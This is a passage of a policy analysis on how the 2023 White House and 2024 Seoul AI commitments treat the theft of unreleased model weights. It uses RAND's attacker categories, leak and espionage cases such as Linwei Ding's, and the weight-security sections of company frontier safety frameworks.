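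## Which attackers the wording implied

Neither text names an attacker. The White House commitments refer to cyber threats and insider threats, and the Seoul commitments refer to "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". These words describe two routes to the weights, one over a network and one through a person with access, but they don't identify who might take either route or how much money, skill and patience that person has. A cyber threat could be a teenager or a foreign intelligence agency, and a defence that stops the teenager may barely delay the agency.

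In the July 2023 White House text, the comparison with trade secrets suggests commercial spies, criminals and disloyal staff, and the preface suggests foreign states as well. Under the Seoul text, the implied attackers depend on the risk threshold each company sets.

### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND's report on weight security includes a scale for comparing these interpretations. It sorts attacks by "operational capacity", which combines the attacker's people, time, money and existing access. The table below condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. The examples follow RAND's descriptions.

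| Category | People | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same trick on hundreds of companies |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal gang, or a disgruntled researcher |
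| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state most wants to succeed |

The categories describe operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. According to the definitions, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal gangs, even though insiders have far less money, because they already have access and RAND judged that robust protection against the two costs about the same.

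The largest practical difference is between OC3 and OC4. RAND concluded that eight of its 38 ways to steal weights are probably infeasible for anyone below OC4, so a company worried only about criminals and its own staff could leave those eight undefended. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company can probably protect its research secrets against OC3 while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. Protecting those secrets against OC4 or OC5 would probably change how the whole organisation works and might require government help. The researchers expect that protecting weights would conflict less with productivity.

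RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* was published on 30 May 2024, ten months after the White House commitments and nine days after the Seoul commitments, so neither set of drafters could have relied on the final version. An interim report had appeared in 2023, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described its list of about 40 methods of attack. The final report lists Anne Neuberger, the White House adviser, among the experts who contributed, and RAND also interviewed eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. People in both the government and the companies therefore knew about attackers of this kind. But the OC labels are a later standard for judging the commitments, and no signatory promised to meet a particular OC level in either text.

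### Commercial spies, criminals and disloyal staff

On the narrowest plausible interpretation, the promise covers only the people who usually steal trade secrets, such as competitors, criminals and employees who leave for a rival. The White House commitments compare weights to a company's most valuable trade secrets, which companies protect with those attackers in mind, and the third commitment doesn't require protection against anyone else. These attackers closely match OC3, whose definition includes criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees and industrial espionage organisations.

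The claim about who steals trade secrets is the doubtful step, because states steal them too. In the US, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government a separate and more serious offence. In January 2010 Google announced that intellectual property had been stolen from its network in an attack from China. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

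A company with that history presumably counts state hackers among the threats to its trade secrets. If so, its promise to protect weights like trade secrets covers state hackers too. A two-year-old start-up that has never detected a foreign intelligence agency in its network might have designed its protection only against criminals and former employees. The attackers implied by the comparison therefore differ by signatory, depending on what each company already feared in 2023.

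Part of the narrow interpretation still holds despite this objection. RAND observed that discussions of commercial security often leave out states' highest-priority operations. Even a company that plans for ordinary state espionage probably doesn't protect its trade secrets against 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars, so the comparison is unlikely to extend to OC5.

### Foreign states

The case that the wording covered state attackers depends mainly on the preface to the July 2023 text. In it, the White House describes security as "safeguarding their models against cyber and insider threats" and sharing best practices and standards. The stated aims are to prevent misuse, reduce risks to society and "protect national security". A hostile state is the thief most likely to damage national security. American officials were already warning about theft by foreign states, so it would be strange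 if the promise left states out.

Within days of the White House announcement, WilmerHale wrote that adversaries, "whether rival companies or nation-states", might try to steal model weights, and presented the third commitment as the response. Ee and O'Brien thought the emphasis on safety and security drew attention to the national security implications of frontier models, but noted that the commitment itself identified insiders as a concern.

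However, the preface isn't part of the companies' commitments. It is written in the administration's voice ("we will work with allies and partners"), and those commitments start below it under their own title. It is also ambiguous, because national security may be the aim only of sharing best practices, the item just before it in the sentence.

The September 2023 White House text drops the preface. Its paragraph on weights is identical to July's, but "national security" remains only in the first commitment, on testing models by attacking them. There it refers to what a model might help someone do, such as build a weapon, not to theft. The White House announcement of the September round doesn't connect weights with national security either.

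If the preface determines which attackers the promise covers, the same paragraph would cover Chinese intelligence for Google, which signed in July, but not for Nvidia, which signed in September and whose technology foreign states want just as much. It makes more sense to treat the preface as evidence of why the government wanted the promise, and as much weaker evidence of what the companies agreed to.

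A theft of model weights can also be a matter of national security if the thief doesn't work for a state. A criminal gang could steal weights and sell them to a state. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, and a theft by one of them would clearly qualify.

A better argument for including states is that the phrase "cyber threats" has no upper limit. In ordinary use it covers government hackers, and a signatory that wanted to exclude them would have needed to say so. The text doesn't specify how hard a company has to try to stop them. The companies promised to "reduce the risk" of unsanctioned release, and they made their commitments "immediately", though nobody could have built defences against OC5 in a few weeks. The most defensible interpretation of the July text is that signatories had to consider state attackers but did not promise to defeat their best operations. That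 could require anything from stopping a clumsy state-sponsored phishing email to stopping a year-long operation by 100 people.

### Whoever pushes the risk over the threshold

The Seoul text omits the trade-secret comparison and does not mention national security. The term "national security" would have been confusing there, because the signatories came from many countries. For the Chinese developer Zhipu, the foreign intelligence agency to worry about might be American. RAND also said that companies will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text mentions home governments only as trusted partners.

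In paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul commitments, a company promises to keep severe risks below its threshold, using measures that include security for unreleased weights. Theft by any attacker can lead to severe harm, so every attacker adds to the total risk. The company has to protect the weights against a given attacker only if the total risk would otherwise exceed the threshold.

Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.5% chance per year that someone steals its model and causes a catastrophe with it. The numbers in the following table are invented.

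| Attacker | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of severe misuse after theft | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Criminal groups (OC3) | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Insiders acting alone (OC3) | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| States, standard operations (OC4) | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| States, top-priority operations (OC5) | 6% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Total | | | 0.40% |

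The chance of theft in a year depends on both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. If states make eight standard attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, and adding these figures is accurate enough when the chances are this small.

States are by far the most likely thieves in this table, but they contribute only about a third of the risk because the company assumes that a state would use the model quietly, for research or for its armed forces, and keep its copy secret. The total risk is below 0.5%, so under the Seoul text the company needs no further protection against anyone.

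Now suppose a security adviser persuades the company that a state might well use the model for a devastating cyberattack, or lose its copy to someone who would. The company changes one assumption, raising the chance of severe misuse by states from 1% to 4%. The state rows become 0.32% and 0.24%, and the total rises to 0.82%. Stopping every amateur, criminal and disloyal employee would still leave 0.56%, which is above the threshold, so the company now has to defend against states. If the other risks stay at 0.26%, it must cut the combined chance of theft by states from 14% to just under 6%.

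A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. With the original table and a threshold of 0.35%, the company could halve the chance of theft by criminal groups, reduce the total to 0.30%, and still leave states out of its plans. The Seoul text limits the total but doesn't specify which attackers a company must deal with, so the company will probably start with whichever are cheapest to stop.

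The objection to this approach is that nobody can check the numbers that decide the result. RAND's experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a company that estimates the danger from publicly known incidents will underestimate it. A company that would rather not pay for protection against states can also avoid doing so by estimating the risk at 1% where a more worried rival estimates 4%, and it may make that estimate in good faith.

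The result also depends on which harms a company counts as severe. If a foreign army used a stolen model to improve its logistics planning, it might damage the developer's home country without causing any harm listed in the company's safety framework. The theft would then add nothing to the company's total, even though American officials had warned about this kind of theft in 2023.

### The Llama leak and the OpenAI intrusion

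Three known incidents involved companies that signed both texts. All three began before July 2023, so none is evidence that a company broke its promise. But they are still useful for checking whether the wording fits how AI companies have actually lost things.

In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on a public message board. The leak didn't require breaking into Meta's servers or more skill than an OC1 attacker has. The leaker was probably an approved researcher or someone who got the weights from one.

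The commitments don't fit such a person well. Someone with authorised access is an insider in a broad sense, but an insider threat program monitors employees and contractors on the company's own systems, and can't monitor what a university researcher does with a downloaded file. The White House promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it is more relevant, since the simplest way to prevent this leak was to give out fewer copies. Mistral's chief executive attributed a similar leak in January 2024 to an employee of a customer that had received an early copy. RAND's list of attack methods includes "organizationally approved access", which seems to describe the problem better than "cyber" or "insider".

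The file taken from Meta contained model weights, the kind of asset the commitments were meant to protect. But the model was weaker than GPT-4, so the July 2023 scope clause would not have covered it. It is also debatable whether weights are still "unreleased" once a company has sent them to many outside researchers.

The attacker in the OpenAI intrusion was more conventional. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not consider the incident a threat to national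 security.

An outside hacker is a cyber threat on any interpretation of the two texts, but the theft would still have fallen outside both promises because the hacker took ideas and no weights. This gap is serious because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains. The method is only useful to someone with enough computing power and skilled engineers, but a lone hacker without them could sell it to a company or state that has both. The belief that the intruder acted alone therefore gave little reassurance about where the information might end up.

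### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He began copying confidential files in May 2022, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Prosecutors said he took information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Some of it concerned chip designs meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft.

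Ding had copied more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account by April 2023, as VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. He founded an AI company in China while still at Google. In December 2023, five months after Google signed the White House commitments, he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later. According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the earlier uploads only after he resigned.

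Ding is an insider, the only kind of attacker that both texts name. But he took chip and data centre secrets, so the promises on weights would not have applied to his thefts even if he had begun a year later.

The case still matters for weights because the commitments compared their protection to that of trade secrets. Ding spent almost a year copying Google's trade secrets, and nobody stopped him. Extending the same monitoring to Google's weights would have satisfied the comparison, though perhaps not the requirement that the program be "robust". Google may well have guarded its weights more closely than its design documents. It is also much easier to notice someone copying out a file of several terabytes than two thousand pages, which could fit on any memory stick.

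The courts took much longer to decide whether Ding was also working for a state. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as benefiting the People's Republic of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, ruling that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he upheld the trade-secret counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

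On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned his company, a Beijing investment firm, and three funds and partnerships connected with that firm. The law behind the sanctions covers significant thefts of American trade secrets whether or not a foreign government took part, so the sanctions do not reinstate the espionage finding.

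### An insider who works for a state

The Ding trial depended on a distinction that is easy to draw in theory, between an employee who steals to start a business and one who steals because an intelligence officer has paid or threatened her. In RAND's categories, an employee who steals weights for the first reason belongs in OC3. One who steals them for the second has an insider's access and a state's resources, so she seems to belong in two categories.

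RAND's definitions mostly resolve this, because each category includes all the capabilities of the ones below it. An OC4 operation can use an insider or a phishing email. An employee recruited by a state is therefore part of a state operation, and the attack's category depends on its sponsor.

An employee who steals a model is harder to stop when a state is behind the theft. An employee acting alone has to work out how to remove a huge file, and may leave obvious traces while learning. A state can supply the method, the equipment and a plausible cover story, and can tell the employee to do nothing suspicious for two years. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device, so the employee might only have to plug something in. A monitoring program that looks for unusual downloads would have a reasonable chance of catching an employee acting alone, but a much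 smaller chance of catching one working for a state.

A candidate placed by a state is harder still to guard against, because the company needs to stop that person before hiring them. Neither set of commitments mentions background checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards in their two highest levels of protection, along with limits on where researchers travel and whom they communicate with. Companies that recruit worldwide would find those rules burdensome, and some of the rules could be unfair to employees who come under suspicion because of their nationality.

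The White House wording has an advantage here because "insider threat" covers lone and recruited thieves equally, and a company doesn't have to know who sent an insider to detect one. The Seoul calculation depends more on that distinction. In the invented table, a recruited employee could fall between "insiders acting alone" and the state rows, and the company would then leave out one of the most dangerous possibilities. Or the company could count the same theft in both places and overstate the risk. After a theft, it might not be able to tell which row was right. In Ding's case, the jury and the judge reached different answers even after a federal investigation and an eleven-day trial.

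### Official texts from October 2023

Other official documents from 2023 might show whether the vague wording on attackers was deliberate. Three of them appeared within four days of each other, about three months after the White House commitments.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, is the most explicit about attackers. It ordered companies developing certain very powerful models to report their physical and cybersecurity protections to the government. One clause covered how they protected the integrity of training against "sophisticated threats", a phrase that security specialists would normally take to include states. The next clause required companies to report who owned and possessed the model weights and how they protected them, but it didn't mention sophisticated threats or any other attacker.

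The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers on the same day. Like the White House text, it calls for an insider threat program, and it repeats the trade-secret comparison almost word for word. The similarity is unsurprising because the July preface had promised work with allies on an international code. The G7 version adds physical security and extends protection to algorithms, servers and datasets, so it would have covered the kind of information that OpenAI and Google lost. It does not name states, criminals or any other kind of outsider.

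The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* came out on 27 October, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It offered companies possible practices and devoted one of its nine sections to security controls, including the protection of model weights. Because it was guidance, it could recommend measures that no company had yet agreed to. The Seoul text, seven months later, addressed security in two phrases.

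The Biden administration was willing to write about sophisticated attackers in a public document by October 2023, though it had not added any to the paragraph on weights in September. The G7 governments reused the trade-secret comparison in their code, which suggests that officials considered it a good standard and had not just written it in haste. The G7 governments didn't name states as attackers either, so the omission in the White House text is poor evidence that its drafters meant to leave states out.

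The comparison can't explain the omission, though. The government could decide the content of an executive order alone, while the commitments needed the agreement of seven companies. Those companies may have resisted any wording that obliged them to stop a foreign intelligence agency. Officials may have thought such wording unnecessary after briefing developers in private, or preferred not to single out China in a document they hoped other countries would copy. No drafts or minutes that would settle the question seem to be public, and documents from October are only indirect evidence of what people meant in July.

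## How companies interpreted the promises

The signatories' own documents are more direct evidence of how they understood their promises. Several White House signatories publicly described how they secured model weights, but their descriptions differed on which weights they meant, whom they were guarding against, and how much work remained. The Seoul signatories later had to explain their security controls in safety frameworks.

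### Seven documents on the White House promise

Microsoft (2023) listed fourteen commitments in a document dated 19 July 2023, two days before the White House announcement. On 21 July, it endorsed all the White House commitments in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) and added several of its own. Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* (2023) on 25 July. Google reported its progress on all eight commitments later that year in *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* (2023).

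The next group of statements came before the Bletchley summit, when the UK government asked several leading AI companies to outline their policies in nine areas, including "security controls including securing model weights". Google DeepMind (2023) answered at length, while Meta (2023) and Inflection (2023) wrote a paragraph or two each. Anthropic's answer, *Security controls including securing model weights*, mostly refers readers to its July post. OpenAI gave its fullest account in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), published fifteen days after the Seoul announcement.

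| Company and date | Which weights | Main measures | Attackers named | In place or intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2023 | Model weights in general, with stricter controls for highly capable models | Encryption, access control, monitoring for stolen data | "Insider or external actors" | Access control in place, encryption intended |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Frontier models and the research behind them | Two-person approval, secure software standards | "The most advanced threat actors" and insiders | Partly in place |
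| Google, 2023 | Proprietary and unreleased models | Internal standards and technical controls | None | In development |
| Google DeepMind, October 2023 | All its models, with more protection for dangerous future ones | Constant monitoring, an insider threat team, test attacks | Insiders | In place, with extra protection against weight theft in development |
| Meta, October 2023 | Unreleased frontier weights, as the White House text defines them | The White House measures, almost word for word | Insiders | General security in place, the specific measures intended |
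| Inflection, October 2023 | Models in general | Limits on access to data and code, technical safeguards, a bug bounty | "A variety of actors" | In place |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Unreleased weights | Approval by several people, expiring access, limits on outgoing traffic | None | Described as current |

### Which weights the companies meant

Meta was the only one of these companies to adopt the White House scope clause. It promised specific measures only for unreleased weights of frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", which excluded any model no more powerful than GPT-4. The exclusion suited Meta, which had just released Llama 2's weights for free. For its other work, Meta said it secured computing environments according to each project's sensitivity.

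Microsoft promised to encrypt model weights "where applicable", and did not limit this to models that beat the frontier or that customers were not yet using. Google DeepMind described the same central security teams and infrastructure for all its models. These companies may have read their White House promises more narrowly, but they saw no practical reason to organise their security around the scope clause, which could have meant moving a model to a less secure server when a competitor released a better one.

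The documents also provide evidence in the dispute over whether "unreleased" weights include those of a model already on sale. Anthropic wanted two-person approval on all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, so its controls would continue after launch. In a comment to the NTIA, the US agency studying open models, Google (2024) asked the agency to urge strong cybersecurity so that developers make weights available "only when intended". This wording treats release as making the weights available, which supports including models already on sale. OpenAI's post is less helpful because it covers the computers used for research and training, and doesn't explain how the company protects the copies of the weights used to serve customers.

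Three companies addressed more than model weights. Anthropic wanted to protect the research that feeds into its models, OpenAI included "algorithmic secrets", and Inflection worried about leaks of methods and safety protocols. The White House text didn't require any of this, but the same engineers and machines often handle both weights and research code, so a company that secures one has good reason to secure the other.

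### Existing practice

Meta explained most clearly why it thought the commitments required little change. It said it had joined because they reflected a growing consensus around "the things that we have been building into our products for years", and it repeated this in four sections of the same document. On security, it said it already had physically secure computing environments and "a variety of insider threat detection programs".

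Yet Meta switched to the future tense for the third commitment. It "will limit" access to model weights to people whose jobs require it and "will have in place" a robust program to detect insider threats. One explanation is that the scope clause didn't yet cover any Meta model in October 2023, since Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4. The passage closely copies the White House paragraph, so it shows little else about how Meta interpreted the commitment. Meta didn't explain which jobs require access to weights or how its existing insider-threat programs would have to change.

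Google DeepMind also described a system that mostly existed already. Google's security staff monitored its products and infrastructure around the clock, a dedicated team handled insider threats, and other teams attacked the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The White House comparison with trade secrets relied on established programs like this one.

This approach is weak because the established program may be worse than the company thinks. Google DeepMind published its description in October 2023, while Linwei Ding's thefts from Google were still undetected. A dedicated insider threat team is evidence of effort, but Ding's case shows that such a team can miss a year of copying.

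Inflection claimed that its security measures were "competitive with the best standards in the field" but declined to disclose all of them, for security reasons. That is a good reason to keep alarm settings secret, but a weaker one for giving so little detail about who can approve access to weights. OpenAI explained its approval process while withholding the details of its detection tools.

### New controls

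Google's progress report covers the third and fourth commitments together, which makes it hard to tell which work was for weight security. It lists a security framework for AI, an expanded bug bounty program and support for a government cybersecurity contest. These are useful, but the framework is advice for any organisation, and the bounties and the contest mainly help to find software flaws. The most relevant item is a set of company-wide rules and safeguards that Google was still developing to keep its models secret, prevent tampering and record where each model came from.

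The progress report mentions insider threats only when it repeats the heading of the third commitment. Google DeepMind described an insider threat program that same autumn, but someone who read only the progress report might conclude that Google had none. Companies left out controls they already had as well as controls they hadn't finished, so an omission from these documents is weak evidence that a control didn't exist.

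Microsoft promised to maintain existing security measures and add new ones. It would "continue to" control access, monitor for external and internal threats and investigate insiders, and model weights "will be" encrypted at rest and in transit. Encryption at rest makes a stored file unreadable without a key, so a thief who copied a disk would get nothing useful. Encryption in transit protects the file as it moves between machines. Encryption offers less protection against an employee with permission to load the weights, because the system normally decrypts the file for them. Microsoft therefore also needed the monitoring it described, which was meant to catch unauthorised copying by insiders or outsiders.

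Microsoft also wanted legislation, treating voluntary controls as only part of the answer to theft. It called for licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that run them, with cybersecurity and physical security among the conditions for a data centre licence. One reason it gave was that "it is currently trivial to move model weights across borders".

Anthropic made the strongest case for new controls. Four days after signing a text that compared weights to trade secrets, it argued that frontier models needed security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main proposal was two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Engineers must ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason, so a dishonest engineer would have to deceive or recruit someone else. Anthropic noted that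 large technology companies already used this method and argued that small AI developers had the resources to do the same.

It also recommended two sets of standards for secure software development. Used together, they create a chain of custody, which is a record connecting a deployed model to the company that developed it. In July 2023, Anthropic was still "in the process of implementing" the recommendations. When it introduced stricter safeguards for its most capable models in May 2025, Anthropic said its security enhancements included two-party authorisation, one of the recommendations, and limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

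It is harder to tell whether the White House promise caused any of this. Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's mentions the commitments, although OpenAI's calls unreleased weights "core intellectual property", a phrase that also appears in the White House text. Both companies also had commercial reasons to protect their models. Google's progress report is better evidence, because it lists the new controls under the third commitment, but Google may have planned the work earlier and then reported it there because it fit.

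OpenAI's post is the most specific of the seven on limiting access. Employees needed approval from more than one person to reach storage containing weights, and the permission expired unless someone renewed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrow permissions so that employees wouldn't ask for broad ones out of convenience. The research network blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations, and an outside security firm had tested the system by trying to break in.

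OpenAI qualified these controls in two ways. It introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "These measures may include", even though it described the architecture as current. It also considered some exceptions vital for research, provided that other controls compensated for them. Such exceptions are probably realistic in a laboratory whose work changes quickly, but a careful thief would look for them. OpenAI also didn't expect current controls to be enough for advanced AI. A month earlier, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had proposed six further security measures to complement them.

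### The attackers companies had in mind

None of the seven documents named a foreign government as a likely thief. Anthropic's came closest, opening with how advanced AI could upset relations between states and calling for public and private organisations to cooperate against "highly resourced malicious cyber actors". Microsoft planned to use threat intelligence from federal briefings, which suggests it was worried about more than amateurs. Inflection wrote that many of the actors interested in AI companies might have threatening cyber capabilities, and Google DeepMind expected attempts at theft to increase as models became more powerful.

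Companies were more willing to discuss insiders. Microsoft, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all mentioned them directly, and OpenAI wanted to reduce unauthorised internal access and the hijacking of employee accounts. Inflection restricted internal access to data and code but did not describe its own staff as a threat. No company explained whether its controls would work against an employee with help from an intelligence agency.

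### How the Seoul frameworks answered paragraph III

Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments lists securing unreleased model weights as one way to limit severe risks. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found weight security measures in eleven of the twelve frameworks that companies had published. Some of these frameworks had been revised since the February 2025 deadline.

None of the eleven security passages that METR quotes cites the Seoul commitments. Companies may acknowledge the commitments in an introduction, but they didn't present any of these controls as a response to paragraph III. Anthropic's framework could hardly have begun as a response to Seoul, since its first version dates from September 2023, eight months before the summit. The Seoul commitments took an approach that a few companies were already using and extended it to the others.

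The White House text bases special protection for weights on how a model compares with the frontier, but most of the frameworks base it on what the model could help someone do. The company tests for dangerous abilities and increases security if it finds them. For example, a model that could give a science graduate substantial help in making a known biological weapon would be high-risk under Microsoft's framework. It would also reach the threshold for Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, where that company's stricter safeguards begin, and probably Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

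The table shows how six companies would protect such a model, according to the frameworks that METR compared.

| Company | Thieves the security should stop | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking | Included, with large exceptions |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Included |
| Google DeepMind | None named, but it recommends the second of its security levels, modelled on RAND's | Not mentioned |
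| Meta | None named, only "hacking or exfiltration" | Not mentioned, but access limited to a core research team or a few experts |
| G42 | Individuals, organised crime, terrorists and state-sponsored groups | Not mentioned |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | Not mentioned |

The differences are large for roughly the same model. RAND's second security level is meant mainly to stop lone professional hackers, not criminal gangs or insiders, so Google DeepMind recommends less protection here than Microsoft or Anthropic. Its actual protection may well be stronger than it recommends, since Google already had an insider-threat team in 2023.

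G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, sets the most demanding standard in the table. At the second of its four security levels, which this model would probably require, theft should be "highly unlikely" even for a state-sponsored organisation. The higher levels add little to this. The third should resist concerted attempts with state support, and the description of the fourth is almost identical. G42 describes the attackers it is guarding against more clearly than most companies do, but it is difficult to tell what the company would do differently as a model became more dangerous.

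xAI presents its answer as an accomplished fact: it "has implemented" security sufficient to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. An employee acting alone would presumably count. The wording implies that xAI did not claim to be able to stop states. It also describes measures against distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale and uses them to train another model with similar abilities. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value this way.

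Microsoft's framework is more specific than its 2023 document. For high-risk models, it restricts the most capable weights to core research, safety and security teams, and calls for test attacks that imitate likely thieves. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can move into or out of networks that hold weights. It admits that security practices for such models need further work and investment.

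In its framework, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous category of model against hacking only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The promise to stop in paragraph IV of the Seoul text has no such exception. Meta also promises to stop developing a model if it reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta's two promises are compatible if it treats inadequate security as a reason to stop, but continuing because better security was too expensive would clearly breach paragraph IV.

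### Why companies linked security to dangerous abilities

The start-up Magic gave the most direct reason for including security in a safety framework. It pointed out that measures such as training a model to refuse harmful requests generally depend on "the models being securely in our possession". Amazon similarly argued that someone who gained access to the weights might remove the model's safeguards.

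Magic and Amazon differed on timing. Magic said it would introduce its measures "if and when" it saw evidence that a model had dangerous abilities. It would first make theft extremely difficult for criminals and other non-state attackers, and only "eventually" for states. Amazon described controls it already used, including encrypted copies of model data and physical security keys for engineers, though it too promised additional measures for models that crossed its thresholds. Cohere, a Canadian company, likewise presented core controls against insiders and outsiders, with tighter internal limits on unreleased weights.

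Waiting for evidence of danger before strengthening security saves money and avoids slowing down research on harmless models. But a company may discover a dangerous ability only after it has trained the model, when copies of the weights are already on its machines. If it then needs three months to improve its security, the weights are under-protected during that time. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring appropriate security controls while a high-capability model is still in development.

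### Anthropic's changing treatment of insiders

In the passages that METR quotes, only Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere mention insiders or employees as a threat. In May 2025, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, changing a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

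The policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. This made the exclusion much wider than it sounds. It covered the people best placed to steal a model, who are also the people the White House promise of insider threat detection most obviously concerns. The definition could also include some employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

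The exclusion limited which attackers Anthropic had to show it could stop before it met its own standard. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report that it had met ASL-3 without having shown that it could stop a theft by someone with access to the weights. It still reported using two-party authorisation as a control on such people that same month, and the standard still covered other employees.

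Anthropic reversed its position in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed a requirement that the company's security protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommended that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. A chief executive can often overrule the security staff, so protecting against one requires controls that no single person can switch off.

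### Waiting for competitors

The 2026 policy changed Anthropic's commitment to pause as well as its treatment of insiders. Under the earlier versions, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Otherwise it might fall behind less careful developers, which it thought would be bad for safety. The new policy therefore made some measures, including one of RAND's higher security levels, depend on what competitors did.

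METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* since February 2026. The latest took effect on 8 July 2026 and has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations and for commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position on its most demanding case, a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. It recommended its fourth security level for such a model, but added that the field "as a whole" would have to adopt it.

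A hypothetical example shows why a company would want its competitors to improve their security too. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one company cuts its own chance to 1%, the total falls to about 20%. If all three do, it falls to about 3%.

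They also show that acting alone still helps. The case for it is stronger if the careful company has the most capable model, because a thief can't get an equally capable one elsewhere. If every company waits for the others, nobody improves. Anthropic's argument is most persuasive for measures so expensive that they would seriously delay a company, such as defences against the best state hackers. It is much less persuasive for controls such as two-person approval, which Anthropic itself said small developers could manage.

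The argument is also hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue anyway. A company could avoid the contradiction by setting a threshold for only the risk its model adds to what competitors already cause, but then its obligations would weaken as its competitors became more careless.

### Companies that publish weights, and one that left them out

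A company that publishes its models' weights can promise to secure them only until release. In the framework that METR included in its comparison, Meta wrote that security for moderate-risk models would "depend on the release strategy". Nvidia, which also supports open release, promised that when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, it would "initially" limit access to essential staff.

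In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a replacement for its framework and described the new one as significantly more rigorous. In the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises a preparedness report for each closed or open frontier release, including an overview of weight security "against external or internal threats". Meta's security promises therefore now cover insiders, at least implicitly. Meta considers state and non-state actors only as potential misusers of a model, not as potential thieves. Neither the framework's introduction nor its governance section mentions the Seoul commitments.

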